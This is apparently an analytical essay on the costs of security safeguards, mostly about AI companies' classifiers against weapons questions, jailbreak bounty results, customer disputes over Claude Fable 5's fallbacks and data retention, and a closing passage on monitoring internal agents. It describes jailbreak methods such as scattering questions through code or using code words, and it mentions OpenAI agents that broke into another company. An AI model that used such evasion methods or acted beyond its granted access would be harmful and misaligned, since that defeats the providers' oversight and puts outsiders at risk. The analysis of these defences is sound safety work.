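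Leaving two-step login optional did the most harm to people who had no say in the decision. Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse their data. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of Snowflake customers, including Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and the phone company AT&T. The security firm Mandiant investigated and reported in *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* (2024) that about 165 organisations might have been exposed. It found no sign of a break-in at Snowflake itself. Malicious software had collected the passwords from infected computers, in some cases years earlier, and the accounts the criminals entered did not have two-step login. The criminals took records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers, who had never dealt with Snowflake.

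Snowflake had offered two-step login, but each user had to sign up for it, and a customer's administrators could not require their staff to use it. In July 2024 Snowflake let administrators require it. In October it made two-step login the default for password users on new accounts, and in December it announced that it would phase out password-only logins, with a target of November 2025. The technology was not new, and it was about as inconvenient for users as before. Snowflake changed its rules because the thefts had shown how much harm the optional setting could do to the company and its customers.

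After heavy losses to ransomware in 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that lacked two-step login, or charged them more. This gave companies a financial reason to adopt it, but insurers often relied on what applicants told them. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had stated on its application that it used two-step login for important systems, when it protected only its firewall that way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case shows that an insurer can punish a false answer, but Travelers discovered this one only after an attack. Counting the companies that say they use two-step login would therefore overstate how much insurers increased its use.

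### Security forms for government suppliers

The US government had the same difficulty with its software suppliers. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that called for secure development practices, such as protecting the computers used to build software and checking where its components come from.

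The White House budget office made this a purchasing rule in September 2022, requiring agencies to obtain an attestation, a signed statement from the supplier that it followed the listed practices. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the White House approved the standard form only in March 2024, nearly three years after the order.

The requirement lasted less than two more years. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the general federal purchasing regulation. On 23 January 2026, the budget office's director, Russell Vought, then withdrew the requirement. Agencies may still ask for the form, and may write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's software components. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*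 (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers, who may now face different demands from each agency.

In the memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Vought also objected that the old rule ignored insecure hardware. The memorandum gives no figures for the burden or for any effect on security.

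At least one industry group, SAFECode, which promotes secure software development, didn't find the form especially onerous, according to Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidelines. Lipner adds that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet those guidelines already.

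If Lipner is right, the form changed little at careful companies except their documents. Any real improvement had to come from careless companies, which could either change their practices or sign the form anyway. Some probably did improve, because false statements to the government carry legal risks, but the government never established how many.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that hospitals and other US healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the early investment, which also suggests that compulsion has limits. However, the organisations that invested voluntarily may have been better run, which would explain part of the difference.

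The federal HTTPS order shows that a mandate can change practice when outsiders can check the result. 18F could test every government website from outside and publish which ones did not comply. An agency that received a supplier's signed form had no comparable way to check how the supplier built its software.

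## Classifiers that block weapons questions

Until 2025, AI companies relied mainly on training to stop their models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Trained models refused plain requests, but almost anyone could find a jailbreak. By early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all added separate classifiers to block what the training missed. These classifiers mostly protect outsiders rather than paying customers, so they are a better test than InstructGPT of whether companies will give up performance, speed or time for safety alone.

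### Anthropic's first version

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules that sets out what they should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company turns these rules into a filter. The rules list permitted topics as well as forbidden ones. For chemical weapons, they permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes many requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic then has models translate and paraphrase these examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised requests. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

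Anthropic used the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and at each word or part of a word it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops. Users can therefore read harmless answers as the model writes them, without waiting for a check of the whole text.

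To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic was most worried about these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which of a model's answers are wrong. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody submitted a method that worked on all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made the product unusable.

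Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system. They based the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of permitted topics. In automated tests with chemical weapons questions, this system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the guarded model's training alone. It added 23.7% inference overhead and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

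The best evidence that the classifiers resist attacks and the best evidence that their drawbacks are small therefore come from different systems. Anthropic did replay some of the attackers' prompts against the improved classifiers, which stopped more of them than the prototype had. But the attackers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, and a determined attacker might have found other weaknesses in its replacement.

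Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic presented increases of 23.7% and 0.38 points as compatible with practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Several people worked on both papers. The researchers were arguing for a new safeguard in the first paper and a more efficient replacement in the second, so they had some reason to describe the increases as they did each time.

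### The filters on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments dating from 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, or for which Anthropic couldn't yet rule this out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company couldn't yet rule it out for Claude Opus 4. It switched the classifiers on as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed the model to be less capable than feared.

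The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, which Anthropic granted after checking the organisation and its security. Anthropic said only that its tests suggested a "moderate" computing overhead. The overhead for classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 23.7%, but Opus 4 took more computing to run, so classifiers of the same size would have added a smaller percentage.

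Anthropic gave up some protection to reduce computation and false positives. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the classifiers in use were smaller than those in its large human tests and had a lower target for false positives, and acknowledges that they might be less robust as a result. In a public challenge that tested the larger classifiers with eight chemical weapons questions, 339 people got past the filter on the first question, and four got answers to all eight after at least 33 hours of work each. Anthropic also ran more powerful classifiers on conversations after they had taken place, when no user was waiting for a reply.

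A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for biologists. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop recently discovered jailbreaks. The success rate of similar attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology could reduce these false positives. The dispute over refusals became more public in 2026, when customers objected to the filters on Claude Fable 5.

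### Cheaper screening in two stages

Anthropic's next version had to fix some weaknesses as well as use less computing. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through computer code and ask the model to put it back together. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers.

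To reduce this, Anthropic now runs a check that takes very little computation on every exchange, and the more computationally intensive check only on suspicious ones. The first check is a linear probe. As a language model processes each word, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute what to write next. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. This adds very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or part of a word, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

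The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring words so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average exceeds a limit, the exchange goes to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. This works better than either score alone because the two tend to be wrong on different exchanges. The second check usually clears exchanges that the probe wrongly flags, so the probe can be oversensitive.

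Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a formula for the average cost of such a system:

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first check, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that go on to the second. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the formula leaves out the rest. Suppose the larger classifier costs 25% as much to run as the model it guards. Checking everything with it would add 25%. Now suppose a probe costs 0.1% and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the share in Anthropic's trial. The total is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5%. The 25% and 0.1% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

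The formula also shows why a probe is so useful as the first check. Anthropic had previously used a small language model for this check, which took about a third as much compute as the larger classifier and passed on about 10% of exchanges. With the same illustrative figures, that system's total compute is 8.3 + 0.1 × 25, or 10.8%. The first check accounts for more than three quarters of this, so reducing the compute for the second check would have saved little. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak is classed as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

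| System | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

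Cunningham and colleagues advertise a 40-fold reduction in computing, but this is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computing of the four. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. The abstract in the conference listing for *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead gives a 5.4-fold reduction and a 0.036% refusal rate, which are the figures for the system without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% overhead for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less computing, because the second classifier uses the same amount whichever model it guards.

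The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system judges real traffic without acting on its decisions. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older classifiers refused only 0.073% in production, so the new rate was about a third lower than what customers had experienced. The version without a probe refused even less, and the probe's main benefit was to reduce computation.

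It is less certain that the new system is also the hardest to break. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks. Attackers found one, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. No attacker in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

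### Filters at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

In April 2025, a month before Anthropic introduced its filter, OpenAI added a comparable monitor to its o3 and o4-mini models. It used a reasoning model to identify requests related to biological and chemical threats. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation. The simulation didn't account for users who reword a blocked question and try again, as a real attacker would. OpenAI stated in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that biology monitors covered every product that used its frontier models.

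By July OpenAI also had a two-stage system. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that checks whether the content is dangerous. The system covers user messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. Because OpenAI's first stage sorts by topic while Anthropic's probe screens for signs of harm, a biologist's ordinary questions are more likely to reach the second stage at OpenAI.

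OpenAI openly preferred false positives to missed threats. In a test with examples chosen to be difficult, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. The rate in everyday use would differ, since most conversations are much easier to judge. Expert testers reported 25 cases in which the system seemed too cautious about safe biology. OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. OpenAI later activated the same safeguards for its main reasoning model, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

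Google DeepMind disclosed much less. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an independent comparison posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the company used classifiers but had published almost nothing about how they worked or how well. Google researchers have since published more detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes probes that detected misuse better than language models did and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though with wide uncertainty. Two companies have now found large savings from the same basic design.

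xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved from possible filters to actual ones within six months. In February 2025 xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) listed input and output filters among measures it might use. By August, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported filters against biological and chemical weapons on both its website and its service for developers. The company attributed them to the model's strong knowledge of both subjects. It didn't explain what the filters were or how often they blocked harmless requests.

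xAI's later filters still appear simpler than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that an input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Attackers seldom ask directly, and a filter that reads only requests can miss a question that the model itself reassembles. xAI was still exploring real-time monitoring as an additional safeguard for its agents in April 2026.

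### Models that anyone can download

All these filters depend on the provider running the model on its own computers. The classifiers are separate programs from the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers. A probe reads the model's own activations, but it is no harder to leave out, because whoever runs the model chooses whether to calculate its score and what to do with it.

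Anthropic therefore treats theft of its weights as one way around the filters. Its plans for Opus 4 included limits on how quickly data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy such a large file. Protecting the weights is thus part of making the filters work, but the 1% overhead doesn't include the resources this takes.

A provider that publishes its model's weights lets anyone run the model without the filters. The provider can still filter the version it hosts, and it can offer a classifier for others to install. A company that runs the model for its own customers might well want one, but a person trying to make a weapon would not install it. Safeguards for such models have to change the weights, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, which can also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

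### Did low cost or an earlier promise lead to adoption?

Anthropic promised safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy before it developed the classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues state that they did their research to meet that policy. Anthropic put classifiers on Opus 4 about six months before it began the trial of the 1% version, so low overhead can't have been the original reason for adoption. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to keep looking for ways to reduce the overhead, since it expected later models to need the same protection.

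Practical drawbacks still determined which filter customers got. Anthropic kept the prototype that refused 44% of traffic out of its products, and began with smaller classifiers for a single type of weapon. In its safeguards report, it argued that its policy did not require measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the policy itself, it has considerable freedom to decide what counts as disproportionate.

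The other companies fit this explanation less well. OpenAI added its first monitor even though it had concluded that o3 and o4-mini were below the level at which its policy called for stronger safeguards. It may have been preparing for later models, or the monitor may have been little enough of a burden to add anyway. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent is closer to Anthropic's case, because OpenAI chose to treat it as above that level without definite evidence, which triggered the safeguards.

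xAI had also made a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that it nevertheless released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. The model card describing its filters is dated the following month. Public criticism, the model's abilities and the example of competitors could each have contributed, and xAI has published too little to separate them.

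Anthropic's decision would be stronger evidence if keeping its promise had required a large sacrifice. The company had already reduced refusals from 44% to a small fraction of traffic by the time Opus 4 was ready. If it hadn't, its policy would have required it to hold the model back or find another safeguard, but it could also have rewritten the policy.

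## Customer objections to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

The filters on Claude Opus 4 blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and few customers would have noticed them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with much broader safeguards. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

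Most of the objections were to three of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It made Fable 5 worse at some work on advanced AI, without telling users when this happened. It also required businesses to accept having their conversations stored for 30 days, even if they had contracts for zero data retention. By September Anthropic had narrowed the biology filter, made the restriction on AI development visible, and announced a way for large customers to hold the stored conversations themselves.

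### Fallbacks in cybersecurity and biology

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, so the company expected customers to prefer a fallback to a refusal. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback and admitted that some flagged requests would be harmless. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves.

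When the filters blocked flagged requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, although nobody tried to evade the filters in those tests. In a separate programme, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

In biology, Anthropic blocked far more than it thought dangerous. It stopped relying on its older, narrower filter because it now worried about well-resourced groups, which can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and because models had become more useful for real scientific problems. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies. Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone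 design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, so the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". In Leike's terms, it accepted a performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax. Biologists lost access to Anthropic's best public model so that programmers and other customers could have it sooner.

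The 5% figure therefore hides large differences between fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several outside evaluators. One of them, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, and again counting every refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93% to 56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

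Another test, Agents' Last Exam, consists of long tasks with checkable results, and Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and on the test as a whole, so the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over were probably not much harder. Evaluators also had trouble telling which model had produced an answer, because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log.

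*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an AI researcher's post in the newsletter Interconnects, describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as sensitive and potentially frustrating. The researcher still thought Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent, because it told users when a filter had been triggered.

In early August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and do more for healthcare professionals.

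The remaining fallbacks are harder to remove because virology, toxicology and molecular design are dual-use fields, in which the same request can serve medicine or a weapon. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A better classifier can learn that a question about a blood test is harmless, but it can't distinguish a virologist from an attacker by the text alone if both would word their request the same way.

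Anthropic has responded by giving less restricted access to customers it has vetted. It planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. For cybersecurity, approved partners can use Mythos 5, while other defenders can apply to a Cyber Verification Program that covers Opus models. These programmes spare some professionals the false positives, but they require an application, and established institutions will probably find it easier to prove their purpose than small firms or independent researchers.

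The restriction still applied to most biologists in December 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. It also says that Anthropic charges for biology requests even when it blocks them before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. If Opus then answers, the customer pays separately for that answer. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, because its false positive rate is higher for them.

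Biologists now lose less when the classifier flags a request and a fallback model answers it. By August, Anthropic was sending these requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

### The hidden restriction on AI development

Anthropic also restricted help with building the most advanced language models, including designing chips and systems for training across many computers. It worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company thought a technical restriction would also slow the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

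With this safeguard, the user saw no notice, and no other model took over. The system card, Anthropic's technical account of the model, listed several ways of making Fable 5 less effective. The company could alter the user's prompt, retrain a small part of the model, or add steering vectors, sets of numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it.

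Interconnects objected mainly to this concealment, and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a visible fallback as it had in biology. Its author, who builds AI models, could no longer trust Fable 5 with that work and suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, criticized the restriction itself. He argued that to slow down AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier research and let everyone else have access, which is roughly the opposite of what Anthropic's rule did.

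The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to stop concealing the restriction from users. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and to give developers a reason for each refusal on the API. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". But Anthropic kept the restriction, which the spokesperson now also defended as a way to stop foreign adversaries from catching up with the United States in AI chips and software.

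Concealment probably had some value as a safeguard, because someone who receives a slightly worse answer may not realise there is anything to get around. If they can see that a filter has blocked their request, they can reword it and try again. The filter still seems to have been workable without concealment. In September, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, and it was still restricting a narrow set of tasks in December.

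This change was the fastest of the three, and probably the least burdensome for Anthropic. Anthropic already had a system of visible fallbacks to copy, and the change did not require it to help anyone build a competing model. The biology filter took about two months to improve because Anthropic had to retrain the classifier and check that it still caught dangerous requests.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared in June

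Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a reason unrelated to these complaints. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

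The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

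Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases and flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably safe. With this margin, someone who gets slightly past a filter usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic said this was the case with the Amazon researchers.

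After the model returned, users complained about blocked biology questions and restricted coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic's customers wanted fewer false positives, but the government, which could take the product off the market, wanted fewer successful bypasses. In the short run, the cybersecurity filter became stricter. A company in that position has a commercial reason to tolerate some annoyed customers, even if it thinks the bypass was minor.

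### Thirty days of stored conversations

The dispute over data lasted longer. Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated systems can check each request only as it arrives. This works poorly when each part of an attack looks harmless on its own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions could suggest preparation for a cyberattack.

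An attacker can also send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hope that one gets through. If each has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Stored conversations make the repetition easier to spot. They can also reveal that a thief is using a customer's stolen login, because the thief's requests differ from the customer's usual ones.

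Under the old contracts, ZDR customers let Anthropic keep the results from its safety classifiers, so it could count how often a customer had triggered them. Storing the text as well lets Anthropic connect requests that no classifier flagged. The company also wanted stored conversations so that it could find and reduce false positives. Customers who refused storage therefore made it harder to fix the over-blocking that other customers complained about.

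The June rule covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models of similar ability. It changed nothing for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes several protections for businesses. By default, Anthropic's employees could not read their conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could in some cases, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic logged every access and deleted the text after 30 days unless a safety system had flagged it or the law required keeping it. If a customer used the model through Amazon's or Google's main AI service, the stored text stayed with that cloud company.

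For many businesses, these protections did not solve the problem. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storage would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation restricts how suppliers may store data but doesn't forbid storage outright. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives more practical reasons. A bank that adds another company to those holding its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Rules may also limit who can see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety, and an Anthropic reviewer would not normally be cleared to read them.

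The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, had a similar objection. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to let Anthropic store the secret questions.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called storage essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. It also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". About a week later, its largest competitor announced that it would not adopt a similar rule.

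### Letting customers hold the data

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and had opened a public beta by late November. The table compares the two systems.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
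|---|---|---|
| Who holds the conversations | The customer, or OpenAI with encryption keys that only the customer controls | The customer, in its own cloud storage |
| Who reviews alerts | The customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer's own security staff |
| Who pays | OpenAI announced no price with the preview | Anthropic charges nothing; the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer |
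| Availability | In tests with early customers in August, with wider release planned to begin in September | Public beta since November 2026 |

In both systems, software still reads the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that when the software finds a possible threat, it sends OpenAI a short signal about the type of activity. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

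Anthropic's version produces a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers can feed these alerts into the security software they already use. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company also runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves its systems.

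The customer's security team is well placed to deal with a stolen password or an AI agent that breaks into a database, because it knows what employees are supposed to be doing and has good reason to stop intruders. But it is a poor safeguard if the customer, or the person reading the alerts, is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by receiving a signal itself. Anthropic can still block individual requests, and it limits EFS to eligible organisations, which presumably excludes some of the riskier ones.

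Until EFS was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 under ordinary ZDR, waiving the data storage it had called essential only weeks earlier. The classifiers still checked each request, and Anthropic may have considered large regulated companies unlikely to misuse the model. Even so, this is the clearest evidence in the dispute that the company would give up some monitoring to win or keep business.

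Several pressures could explain the decision. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Kate Jensen, its head of Americas, told CNBC that the work took hundreds of hours, so it probably began before OpenAI's preview. OpenAI may still have hastened the announcement or the temporary waiver. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and earned most of its revenue from businesses.

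EFS gave Anthropic's most valuable customers an alternative to the June rule. Smaller organisations that had ZDR contracts but did not qualify for EFS still had to accept 30 days' storage or use a model other than Fable.

### Did customers reject monitoring or lose interest in the model?

Most of the evidence suggests that large businesses could accept automated monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding their data and deciding who could read it. They already monitored their own employees, and zero-data-retention customers had let Anthropic keep classifier results before June. The Stack points out that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still requires customers to store conversations where Anthropic's systems can check them. Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief at Wells Fargo, welcomed that division of work in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs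 stay in your cloud*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

This evidence comes mainly from companies that helped to design EFS and agreed to praise it publicly. A business that disliked any monitoring might have bought from someone else. The temporary waiver also allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 without monitoring across conversations, so their use during those months doesn't show that they accepted such monitoring. The number that moved to EFS once they could would be more informative, but it doesn't appear to be public.

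Revenue and usage figures for Fable 5 also seem not to be public, so it is impossible to say how much business Anthropic lost because of the safeguards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's investor prospectus, notes that Anthropic's very rapid growth slowed in the third quarter. That growth is for the whole company, and too much else happened at the time to attribute the slowdown to filters or data storage. Fable 5 had just returned from its suspension of almost three weeks, and Anthropic was limiting subscribers' use of the model because the company was short of computing capacity. Customers could also switch to the cheaper Opus 5 or to OpenAI's new GPT-5.6.

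Anthropic had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge for it by use. In July it instead made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6. Because price and availability were changing at the same time as the safeguards, any of the three could have caused a fall in use.

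## Monitoring AI agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The objections to Claude Fable 5 came from customers, who could switch to another company. OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI agents in their own work, to write code, run experiments and take tests. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Monitoring these agents takes computing and sometimes interrupts research, but it doesn't inconvenience customers. Leike had suggested that a company might accept a much higher tax on internal research than on a product. OpenAI did roughly that in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company, when it accepted an overhead of about 20% on some of its research computing.

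### OpenAI's promise of 2023

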